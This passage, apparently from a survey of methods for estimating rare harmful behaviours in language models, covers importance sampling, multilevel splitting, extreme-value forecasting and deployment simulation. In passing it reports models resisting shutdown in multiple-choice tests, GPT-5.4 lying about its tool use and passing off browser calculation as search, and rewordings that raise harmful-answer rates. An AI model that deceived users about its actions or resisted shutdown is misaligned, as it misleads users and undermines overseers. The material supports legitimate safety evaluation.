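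Asking the same judge to rate an output again adds little, because a judge that misreads an output will usually misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times on one benchmark, and the correlation $\rho$ between ratings of the same item was 0.50 to 0.93. Ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and more ratings cannot raise that number above $1/\rho$.

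Drawing more samples makes a false positive more likely when the result is "at least one flagged output". With a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, a harmless prompt has a 63 per cent chance of at least one flag in 10,000 samples. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated every request 100 times. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted a success on every request, while manual inspection found success on about 42 per cent of them.

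The results of Angell and colleagues could have the same problem. They acknowledge that judge models make mistakes, and they do not report a human check of the flagged outputs. In their table, Olmo-3-7B had no flagged output on 82 per cent of queries, so if false flags were equally likely on every query, the judge's false-positive rate on that model's outputs was at most about 2 in 100,000. The rate may be higher for the other four models, which write differently. An unknown part of the 74.0 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B could be false flags, and reading the flagged outputs for the queries that have only one or two would show how much.

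## Estimating behaviours too rare to appear in ordinary samples

Measuring a rate of one in a million by plain sampling takes roughly 100 million outputs. Few testers can generate that many for one prompt, let alone for hundreds. Physicists and engineers have the same difficulty when they estimate the rates of slow chemical reactions and structural failures. They make the rare event happen more often, then correct the estimate to account for the increase. Researchers have recently adapted several of these methods to language models.

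### Weighting samples from a less safe model

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that undesirable outputs are often frequent in a freshly trained model, and that later training only makes them improbable. A less safe variant of the tested model may therefore show a behaviour within hundreds of samples when the tested model would need millions. Importance sampling draws outputs from such a variant, called the proposal model, and weights each output that shows the behaviour to correct for the difference between the two models.

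Write $p(y\mid x)$ for the probability of output $y$ under the tested model and $q(y\mid x)$ for its probability under the proposal. Then

$$p_x=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,J(x,y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat p_x=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,J(x,y_i),\quad w_i=\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}$$

The two $q$'s in the first sum cancel, leaving the per-prompt probability defined earlier. The second expression estimates this probability from $n$ outputs of the proposal. Both probabilities in a weight must follow the decoding rule that the estimate describes.

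Suppose 50 of 500 outputs sampled from the proposal show the behaviour. If each of the 50 is a thousand times less likely under the tested model than under the proposal, each has a weight of 0.001, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001. In 500 samples from the tested model, the behaviour would not appear at all 95 per cent of the time. The relative standard error of the weighted estimate is about 13 per cent, and plain sampling would need about 550,000 outputs to be as precise.

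Savings that large depend on equal weights. The ideal proposal would produce only outputs that show the behaviour, in the same proportions as the tested model does. Every weight would then equal $p_x$, so a single sample would give $p_x$ exactly. Building this proposal requires already knowing $p_x$, so in practice the weights vary, and a few hits with large weights can dominate the total.

Angell and colleagues, whose 10,000-sample runs appeared in the previous section, used importance sampling to reach similar estimates more cheaply. For each tested model they had a family of candidate proposals that departed from it to different degrees. A stronger departure produces more hits but also more uneven weights, so the most harmful candidate is usually not the best. To choose, they drew outputs from a random mixture of the candidates, weighted the hits, and picked the candidate $q_\phi$ with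 the lowest value of

$$-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,J(x,y_i)\,\log q_\phi(y_i\mid x)$$

This favours candidates that give high probability to the harmful outputs the tested model is most likely to produce. The study chose one proposal for each tested model using a tenth of the requests, then used it for all the requests.

With 1,000 weighted samples per request, the estimates for most requests were close to those from 10,000 plain samples on all five models. The paper reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 samples can estimate a probability of about 0.0001. Importance sampling also worked for two milder faults, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts), on 20 leading questions for each. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy,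 the rarer fault.

The comparison includes only requests for which the 10,000 plain samples contained at least one hit. These are about 56 of the 313 requests for Olmo-3-7B and about 85 for Phi-4. The comparison therefore misses large overestimates for the other requests, such as an estimate of 0.01 for a request with no hits in 10,000 samples.

Some published estimates are too low for plain sampling to confirm. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. The true probability cannot be zero at temperature 1 without truncation, so the zero means only that none of the weighted samples counted towards the estimate. Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the refusals. One rewording raised the estimate for Phi-4 to 0.0015, and another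 raised the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.14. Plain sampling of the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful outputs within fewer samples, which supports those estimates but does not confirm the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹².

Longer outputs have more uneven weights, because each weight is a product with one factor per token. Suppose the logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of 0.1, independently from token to token. Over 400 tokens, the logarithm of the weight then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √400 = 2. If it follows a bell curve, 1,000 samples are about as informative as 1,000 × e⁻⁴, or 18, equally weighted ones. At 1,600 tokens the standard deviation is 4, and a single output effectively determines the estimate. *Foresight* (2026), a study of rare events in physical systems, found that weights from the proposal alone also degenerated over long paths in simulations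 of a small molecule. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that do not write out their reasoning first. They also give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations, but both add more factors to each weight.

False flags also distort the estimate more than in plain sampling. If the proposal refuses in 80 per cent of samples and the tested model refuses almost always, a typical refusal has a weight of about 1.25. One refusal that the judge wrongly flags among 1,000 samples then adds 0.00125 to the estimate, more than a thousand times a true rate of one in a million. Checking the flagged samples with the largest weights by hand catches this error and takes little effort.

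### Rare prompts instead of rare outputs

An earlier statement of the problem put all the chance into the prompt. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used greedy decoding, so each prompt had exactly one output, and asked how often a random prompt $x$ from a distribution $D$ would make the model $M$ pick a given token $t$:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\,[M(x)=t]$$

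The researchers defined eight prompt distributions exactly, such as strings of random hexadecimal characters or random English words, with every token drawn independently. The models were transformers of one, two and four layers, small enough to run on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts per distribution to find the true rates of output tokens. For each model and distribution, the researchers picked 256 target tokens with true rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and limited each estimation method to 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model.

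Two of the methods use importance sampling over prompts. They draw more of the prompts that raise the target token's score, then weight every hit by the ratio of the prompt's original probability to its new one. The simpler method adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately. The other changes prompts one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that only work together. The simpler method did better on the smaller models, and the other did better on the larger ones.

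This kind of search is at least as hard as finding an attack, and it gives an estimate of zero if it never finds a prompt that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which needs no example of the behaviour. Their main version records the model's last-layer activations for $n$ random prompts and splits each activation vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the prompts. It then treats the parts as independent, combines every first part with every second part, and counts how many of the $n^2$ combinations would give the target token the highest score.

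Suppose the model outputs the token only when both parts are unusually large, and each is that large for one prompt in 10,000. If the parts are independent, the true rate is 10⁻⁸. A sample of 65,536 prompts will contain, on average, between six and seven large values of each part, but almost certainly no prompt with both. Pairing every value of one part with every value of the other gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 43 have both parts large, which gives the correct rate. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other at their extremes. If the two are never large together, the true rate is zero, but the estimate is still 10⁻⁸.

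Both kinds of method beat plain sampling, and both versions of the prompt search beat activation extrapolation. The score was a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true rate $p$ to the estimate $q$:

$$\frac pq-\ln\frac pq-1$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits safety work. Before scoring, the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a correction curve fitted to the known rates of the other tokens. Someone testing a real model has no known rates to fit and should expect larger errors. The known rates are also rough for the rarest tokens, since 4.3 billion prompts yield only about four hits for a token with a rate of 10⁻⁹.

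### Reaching a rare event in stages

A tester who can grade how close a reply comes to the behaviour can divide one rare event into several common ones. If $S$ is the severity of a reply, $\tau$ the severity that counts as the behaviour, and $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K=\tau$ a rising series of thresholds, with $L_0$ below every possible score, then

$$\Pr(S\ge\tau)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(S\ge L_k\mid S\ge L_{k-1})$$

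*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives this formula for adaptive multilevel splitting, a method that chooses the thresholds from the samples as it goes. A close relative in engineering is called subset simulation. Applied to prompts, it works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ prompts from the chosen distribution, collect a reply to each and score its severity.
2. Set the next threshold at the score that the top tenth of the replies reach, and discard the other prompts.
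3. Refill the set to $N$ by making small random changes to the surviving prompts. Keep a changed prompt only if its reply still reaches the threshold. The rule for accepting changes preserves the proportions that the original distribution has above the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the replies reach the final threshold. Multiply 0.1 for each completed stage by the share of the last set that shows the behaviour.

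Suppose each set has 200 replies, three stages pass, and 40 of the last 200 replies show the behaviour. The estimate is 0.1³ × 40/200 = 0.0002. It takes 740 replies (200 + 3 × 180), because each new set reuses the 20 survivors from the one before. At that rate, 740 plain samples would have a 14 per cent chance of containing at least one reply that shows the behaviour.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version named RARETRAP that needs only the tested model's replies. Text has no built-in measure of how close two prompts are, so RARETRAP uses a second model, the surrogate, to make small changes to a prompt. It draws 200 numbers from a bell curve, converts them by a fixed formula into 40 points in the space where the surrogate represents its tokens, and replaces each point with the nearest token. Changing the 200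 numbers slightly then changes the prompt slightly. The procedure also defines the prompt distribution exactly, but the 40 tokens need not form a sentence.

The study measured two faults that waste computing power: replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies with a repetition score of at least 0.99. The score is one minus the product of the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences. If only a fifth of the sequences of each length are distinct, the score is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. The method depends on both faults being matters of degree, because a yes-or-no judge provides nothing to rank until the first hit.

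Ten open-weight models went through 40 combinations of model, surrogate and fault. In 16 of them at least a tenth of the first 200 replies already showed the fault, so the estimate is a plain count. The rest took between 1,900 and 3,700 replies. These are some of the estimated chances of a reply of 20,000 tokens or more:

| Tested model | Surrogate: the tested model itself | Surrogate: Qwen3-0.6B |
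|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.545 | 0.0093 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 | 0.018 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.0039 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |

Changing the surrogate changed the estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B by a factor of nearly 60, and Nemotron looks far worse than Mistral-7B in one column and far better in the other. Prompt length matters as well. For Qwen3-14B with the Qwen3-0.6B surrogate, the estimate was 0.010 with 20-token prompts and 0.00086 with 80-token prompts. Eshra and colleagues state that a different surrogate means a different prompt distribution and so a different quantity, and that none of these figures estimates how often users will meet the fault. Models are comparable only when the surrogate and the settings are the same. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate for all ten models, the estimates for long replies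 run from 0.0013 for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 1.0 for Phi-4-reasoning. (The paper's text gives Qwen3-14B's 0.0039 as the lowest, but its own table has the smaller number.)

RARETRAP needs only a model's replies, so it also works on proprietary models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, with the limit set at 6,000 tokens, the thresholds rose from 492 to 1,022 and then 2,243 tokens. The estimated probability of reaching the limit was 0.000233, which corresponds to 233 of the last 1,000 replies reaching it. The estimate was 0.000335 at high effort with a limit of 20,000 tokens, and 0.013 for GPT-5.4 at its highest effort. The provider's safety filter blocked 73 per cent of the original prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but about 30 per cent of those in the fourth set, so these estimates describe the model together with its filter.

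In four settings, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell inside the 95 per cent interval from plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that those settings cover.

Other results in the paper suggest errors of about a factor of two. Any reply that reaches 32,768 tokens has also reached 20,000, so reaching the higher limit cannot be more likely. Yet the estimate for Qwen3-14B was 0.0076 at 32,768 tokens and 0.0039 at 20,000. If the samples within each stage were independent, each estimate would have a relative standard error of about 14 per cent. But every prompt in a later set descends from one of 100 survivors and resembles its relatives, and this dependence probably explains part of the gap.

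Tied scores cause a different error. The formula counts each stage as a factor of 0.1, but more than a tenth of the replies may reach the threshold when many have the same score. In one run on Qwen3-14B, the threshold was 275 tokens at two stages in a row. Counting the second stage as another factor of 0.1 would make the estimate ten times too low, because the event had not become any rarer. The paper gives no estimate for that setting.

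### Steering a single output towards the rare event

The same statistical tools work on the output when the prompt stays fixed. Dorman and colleagues edit a finished completion over and over. At each step they cut the text at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result. The accepted texts form a Markov chain, and with a suitable acceptance rule the chain samples from a tilted version of the model:

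$$p_\lambda(y)=\frac{1}{Z(\lambda)}\,e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}\,p(y)$$

Here $\phi$ is a measured property of the text, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the tilt, and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For completions of equal length, the chain accepts a new text with probability $\min(1,\,e^{-\lambda(\phi_{\text{new}}-\phi_{\text{old}})})$. Suppose $\phi$ measures how hard a text is to read and $\lambda=-0.5$. The chain always accepts a text that is 4 points harder and accepts one that is 4 points easier with probability $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135, so it drifts towards unusually difficult writing.

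Recovering the original rate means undoing the tilt, which requires $Z(\lambda)$. Dorman and colleagues run chains at several strengths, including weak tilts whose samples overlap with ordinary text, and pool them. If a share $\alpha_j$ of the pooled samples comes from strength $\lambda_j$, each sample gets the weight

$$w(y)=\frac{1}{\sum_j \alpha_j\,Z(\lambda_j)^{-1}\,e^{-\lambda_j\phi(y)}}$$

The unknown $Z$ values appear in their own estimating equations, so a program solves for them all together. Physicists call this method umbrella sampling. It fails when neighbouring strengths share too few texts to link them, or when a chain keeps producing variations of one text. Dorman and colleagues chose TinyStories-8M, a model with a few million parameters trained on children's stories, because they could generate millions of samples from it. They measured readability and the log-probability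 of the completion, and left safety evaluation, which needs more specialist knowledge, to later work.

Sequential Monte Carlo generates many outputs in parallel and, at intervals, duplicates the promising partial outputs and drops the others. Whether a partial output is promising depends on text the model has not yet written, so *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) adds a twist function, which scores a partial text by how likely it is to lead to the desired kind of output. This function has to be trained, usually on ordinary samples, but *Foresight* points out that these contain almost no successes when the event is rare. Liu, Wu and colleagues combine twist functions with staged thresholds in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (2026). Eshra and colleagues class this method with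 those for cases where the rare draw is the output rather than the prompt.

### Mixing two models and extrapolating back

Importance sampling uses only the two end points, the tested model and its less safe variant. A newer method also samples from mixtures between them. At every token, software combines the raw scores of the two models:

$$z^{(\alpha)}=\alpha\,z^{\text{tested}}+(1-\alpha)\,z^{\text{variant}}$$

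This is the variant at $\alpha=0$ and the tested model at $\alpha=1$. The tester measures how often the behaviour appears at values of $\alpha$ where it is still fairly common, plots the logarithm of the rate against $\alpha$, fits a straight line and extends it to $\alpha=1$ to estimate the tested model's rate.

Suppose 100 samples at each setting give 40 hits at $\alpha=0.3$, 16 at 0.4, 6 at 0.5 and 2 at 0.6. The fitted line reaches 0.0004 at $\alpha=1$. If the last setting had given one hit instead of two, which could easily happen by chance, the line would reach 0.0001. Because $\alpha=1$ is far from the last measured point, a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the estimate. More sampling at low $\alpha$ also cannot show whether the trend stays linear beyond the last point.

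The evidence for the method comes from tests on Qwen3-4B and one less safe variant, using harmful requests from the public set HarmBench that Qwen3-4B had refused 100 times out of 100. The method had to separate requests with at least one harmful answer in 100,000 samples from those with none. It did this as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples, and it also beat importance sampling. But this task only tests whether the estimates rank the requests correctly, so a method that made every estimate ten times too low would do equally well.

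The estimate can be too low if the two models fail in different words. Suppose the less safe variant of the office assistant that guards the code 7291 almost always leaks it in digits, while the tested model leaks it in digits once in a million replies and spelled out in words once in 100,000. Adding the models' raw scores multiplies powers of their probabilities, so wording that the variant almost never uses stays rare in every mixture. The fitted line therefore follows the leaks in digits down to one in a million, but the true rate, counting both forms, is eleven times higher.

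A possible fix is to cap the ratio between any token's probability under the mixture and its probability under the tested model. With a cap of 1.05 per token, the mixture can make a behaviour at most 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times as likely over 100 tokens. Dividing the behaviour's rate in the mixture by 131 then gives a lower bound on its rate in the tested model, subject only to sampling error in the measured rate.

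### When a method never visits part of the behaviour

The spelled-out code causes the same problem for importance sampling, even though it involves no extrapolation. Suppose the proposal leaks the code in digits in 20 per cent of its outputs, spells it out in one output in a million, and otherwise refuses. A leak in digits then has a weight of 0.000001/0.2, or 0.000005, while a spelled-out leak has a weight of 0.00001/0.000001, or 10.

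In 1,000 samples the tester gets about 200 leaks in digits and reports a rate of one in a million, with a standard error of about 6 per cent. The true rate is eleven in a million. About one such run in a thousand contains a spelled-out leak, which raises that run's estimate to about 0.01. These rare high estimates make the method unbiased, meaning correct on average, but the other 999 runs give estimates that are too low and look precise.

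Methods that work in stages can miss part of the behaviour at the first stage. Suppose severe replies come from an isolated group of prompts with a total probability of 0.0001, whose neighbours all get ordinary replies. A first set of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. Later sets are made by slightly changing the prompts kept from the previous stage, so they are unlikely to reach the group, and the counts at each stage do not show that it was missed.

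An unvisited region can only make an estimate too low, so a low estimate from any of these methods is weaker evidence than a high one whose hits a person has read. (Adding up the exact probabilities of the harmful outputs found turns this into a proved lower limit, which belongs with formal reachability analysis.)

### Checking an estimate

Plain sampling is the most direct check, and it can show that an estimate is too low with far fewer samples than it would need to measure the rate. If the door-code estimate of one in a million were right, 300,000 plain samples would contain 0.3 leaks on average, and three or more leaks would be very unlikely. At the true rate, the average is 3.3. For estimates around 10⁻¹², no practical number of plain samples is enough for this check, and the tester should report only that the rate is below the upper limit plain sampling supports.

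A second check is the effective sample size, computed from the weights of the hits:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For fifty hits of weight 0.001, the formula gives 50. If one of them has a weight of 0.5 instead, the formula gives 1.2 and the estimate rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011, nearly all of it from that one output. Such a result is a reason to read that output and draw more samples. But the formula includes only the weights of outputs that were sampled. In the door-code example it gives about 200, which looks excellent. The average weight over all samples, hits and refusals together, should be 1, and in that example it is, so this check looks fine too.

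*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) shows that two methods with similar effective sample sizes can differ greatly in accuracy. The paper tests methods that run many partial outputs at once, each carrying a share of the total probability, and split or merge them according to a measure of progress. On one prompt, plain sampling put the rate at 9.06 × 10⁻⁵. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo averaged 1.54 × 10⁻⁴, which is 70 per cent too high, with a spread of 5.23 × 10⁻⁴, and 7.5 per cent of its runs gave zero. A weighted ensemble that took its measure of progress from the model's first layer was only 11 per cent off, though its effective sample size was 752, compared with 743 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Repeating the whole run several times would have revealed the difference, because the estimates from twisted sequential Monte Carlo varied so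 much.

Repeating the runs does not help when they all miss the same form of the behaviour, so the tester needs a second proposal that produces the behaviour in a different way. A variant that spells the code out in 20 per cent of its outputs and almost never writes digits would give an estimate of one in 100,000, ten times the first. Pooling equal numbers of samples from both proposals, with weights $p/(\tfrac12 q_1+\tfrac12 q_2)$, gives the correct estimate of eleven in a million. Agreement between two proposals is weak evidence if they are slight variations of each other, because both can miss the same outputs.

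A known example of the behaviour also helps. If red-teamers or users have ever got the tested model to spell out the code, the tester can compute that output's weight without sampling. If the weight is 10 when the usual hit has a weight of 0.000005, the proposal produces that wording far too rarely.

The tester can also try the method on a harmless behaviour whose rate is already known. With access to the next-token probabilities, the tester can compute the exact chance that a reply opens with a given phrase, however small. Ten opening phrases with a combined probability of one in a million make a good trial, provided that the proposal rarely uses some of them. For RARETRAP, the tester can plant a fault. For instance, the software could return a fake 20,000-token reply whenever the first of the 200 random numbers exceeds 4.26, which happens about once in 100,000 draws. If the method misses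 a planted fault with no milder cases nearby, it would probably also miss a natural fault that is similarly isolated.

The methods differ in the access they need, in the quantity they estimate and in how far anyone has tested them:

| Method | Access needed | What the estimate describes | Tested range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with a less safe variant | The model's weights | Per-prompt probability | Five open models, with agreement down to about 10⁻⁴ |
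| Prompt search | Weights, to compute gradients | Population rate over random-token prompts, greedy decoding | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, on models of one to four layers |
| Activation extrapolation | Internal activations | Population rate over random-token prompts, greedy decoding | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, less accurate than prompt search |
| RARETRAP | Replies only, plus an open surrogate model | Population rate over surrogate-defined prompts | Twelve models, with estimates down to about 2 × 10⁻⁴; four settings compared with plain sampling |
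| Markov-chain editing | Continuing a text from any chosen point | Distribution of a measured property for one prompt | TinyStories-8M |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Next-token probabilities and a trained twist function | Per-prompt probability | 70 per cent off at a rate of 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mixing and extrapolating back | Raw scores of both models | Per-prompt probability | Qwen3-4B, as a sorting of requests checked against 100,000 samples each |

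## Forecasting from a small test to the scale of deployment

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 prompts and users then send it a million more. If all the prompts come from the same distribution, the chance that the most dangerous of them all was in the test is about one in a thousand. Even if the developer measured every tested prompt perfectly, they would not know how bad the worst prompt in deployment will be.

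*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, tries to forecast a model's behaviour at the scale of deployment from the trend among the worst prompts in a small test.

### Fitting the upper tail

The tester starts with an estimate of the per-prompt probability $p_x$ for each of $m$ prompts and turns each one into a score, using natural logarithms:

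$$\psi=-\log(-\log p_x)$$

A probability of 0.001 has a score of −1.93, 0.5 has a score of 0.37, and 0.99 has a score of 4.60. Every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending a trend in the scores always gives a valid probability.

Next, the tester takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line by least squares. Here $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score $\psi$ or more:

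$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many draws, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many draws approaches one of three shapes. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share of draws above a high value falls exponentially as the value rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores behave this way. They argue by analogy with training, where a model's average error falls as a power of the amount of computation used, because drawing more prompts to find the worst one is also a kind of optimisation.

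The assumption matters because the line eventually passes every threshold below 1. The method therefore always predicts that, with enough prompts, one of them will trigger the behaviour almost every time it is used. It cannot describe a model in which no prompt triggers the behaviour with probability above 0.05.

To find the score that one prompt in $n$ reaches, the tester sets $S=1/n$, solves for the score and converts it back to a probability:

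$$Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad Q_p(n)=e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

(The paper prints $\log n-b$ in the first formula, but the line before it gives a plus sign.)

Take an invented test of 1,000 prompts whose ten highest probabilities are 0.02, 0.008, 0.005, 0.003, 0.002, 0.0015, 0.0012, 0.0009, 0.0007 and 0.0006. The highest has $S=1/1000$, the next 2/1000, and so on. The least-squares fit gives $a=-3.60$ and $b=-11.84$, which leads to these forecasts:

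| Number of prompts $n$ | Probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.56 |

Jones and colleagues derive three forecasts from such a line.

- **Worst-prompt risk** is the largest per-prompt probability among $n$ prompts, and the forecast is $Q_p(n)$. For 100,000 prompts it is 0.33, about 17 times the highest value in the test.
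- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts whose probability is above a chosen threshold. In the example, about one prompt in 6,900 exceeds 0.1 and one in 520,000 exceeds 0.5.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one hit when each of $n$ prompts gets a single output, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. A program simulates it by drawing prompts at random, with the top $1/m$ of probabilities taken from the line and the rest from the test. If the other 990 prompts in the example have probabilities that add up to 0.03, the population rate is 0.000114 and the aggregate risk for 10,000 prompts is 0.68. Using the test results alone would give 0.52.

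The worst prompt in deployment also depends on luck. Even if the line in the example were exactly right, the worst of 100,000 prompts would be above 0.33 in 63 per cent of deployments and between 0.23 and 0.62 in 90 per cent.

An error in one of the ten points changes the forecasts too. If the highest probability in the test were 0.01 instead of 0.02, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 0.33 to 0.24. The share of prompts with a probability above 0.5 would fall much further, from one in 520,000 to one in 2.3 million.

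### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts. They divided the prompts into small test sets and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, so they could compare each forecast with a measured value. In most of these experiments, the "behaviour" was producing one fixed sentence containing a key fact, because they could calculate its exact probability from the next-token probabilities without sampling.

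A second experiment used 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. In both experiments, the alternative method was a log-normal fit, which assumes that the prompts' scores follow a bell curve. The paper gives the average errors in powers of ten, and the table shows them as factors.

| Forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, log-normal fit |
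|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: worst-prompt risk | 47× | 235× |
| Dangerous substances: behaviour frequency | 6× | 4,500× |
| Dangerous substances: aggregate risk | 19× | 330× |
| Misaligned actions: worst-prompt risk | 1.1× | 1.3× |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 11× | 12,500× |

The log-normal fit does badly because ordinary prompts, which make up nearly all of the data, determine its shape. Its errors are worst for behaviour frequency, because a modest error in the highest scores greatly changes the estimate of how many prompts pass a threshold.

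In the paper's best-known result, forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sizes tested for worst-prompt risk, the figure was 72 per cent. At the closest setting in the paper's tables, 1,000 prompts to 90,000, the average error was a factor of 16. If 86 per cent of those forecasts were also within a factor of ten, the rest were off by a factor of at least about 300 on average.

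For the dangerous substances, the line underestimated the worst-prompt risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal fit. A perfectly placed line would underestimate it 63 per cent of the time, so the method is biased towards overestimating, which is the safer direction.

The fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm, because a model can reveal the same fact in many wordings. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 outputs per prompt and counting the outputs that contained a key term. Their forecasts of worst-prompt risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but the deployment sets had at most 10,000 prompts. When no test prompt reached a probability of 0.5 but a deployment prompt did, the forecast predicted this 75 per cent of the time.

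The deployment sets were at most about a thousand times larger than the test set, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that sets of this size could have served as tests themselves. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but have not checked it at that scale. They also give no uncertainty intervals for their forecasts.

### Rewordings and unseen prompts

Rewording a request can move it far up or down the distribution. Angell and colleagues estimated a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of the question's 25 rewordings, the estimate was 0.28, about two million times higher. The estimate rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19 for Phi-4 and from 0.0002 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B.

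The highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, but plain sampling confirmed that the effect is large. With 100 outputs per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 per cent of the original requests and to 61 per cent of their worst rewordings. The figures were 5 and 31 per cent for Phi-4, and 17 and 64 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the increase may come from rewordings that changed the meaning of the request. In one example, the original request described a card dispute as a way to "trick" a shop into giving a refund, and the rewording left this out.

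A test with one wording per request misses much of the variation in deployment. To forecast behaviour in deployment, the test needs to include the wordings users send, in roughly the proportions they send them.

Angell and colleagues also made a forecast without fitting a line. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of tested prompts whose probability is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

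$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

The forecasts closely matched the results when 30 per cent of the 7,725 rewordings were randomly assigned to the test and the rest to deployment. This was an easy trial, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set and most requests had rewordings in both.

The formula also fails where forecasts matter most. If none of the roughly 2,318 tested prompts exceeds $\tau$, then $F(\tau)=1$ and the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts. But even if the prompts were independent, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share above $\tau$ would be 0.0013, which allows a chance of up to 73 per cent that at least one of 1,000 new prompts exceeds $\tau$. Predicting beyond the worst tested prompt requires an assumption about the tail, such as the straight line.

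### Replaying real conversations

Another approach is to make the test as similar to deployment as possible. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how researchers at OpenAI do this with a method called Deployment Simulation:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, and remove identifying details.
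2. Keep each conversation up to that message, delete the old reply and have the unreleased model write a new one.
3. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and use automated judges to count the known kinds. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
4. After release, run the same judges on a sample of real replies and compare the rates.

The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times that. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

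| Misbehaviour | Rate for previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, whereas assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of 3.2.

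That simple assumption is hard to beat. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, but nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be.

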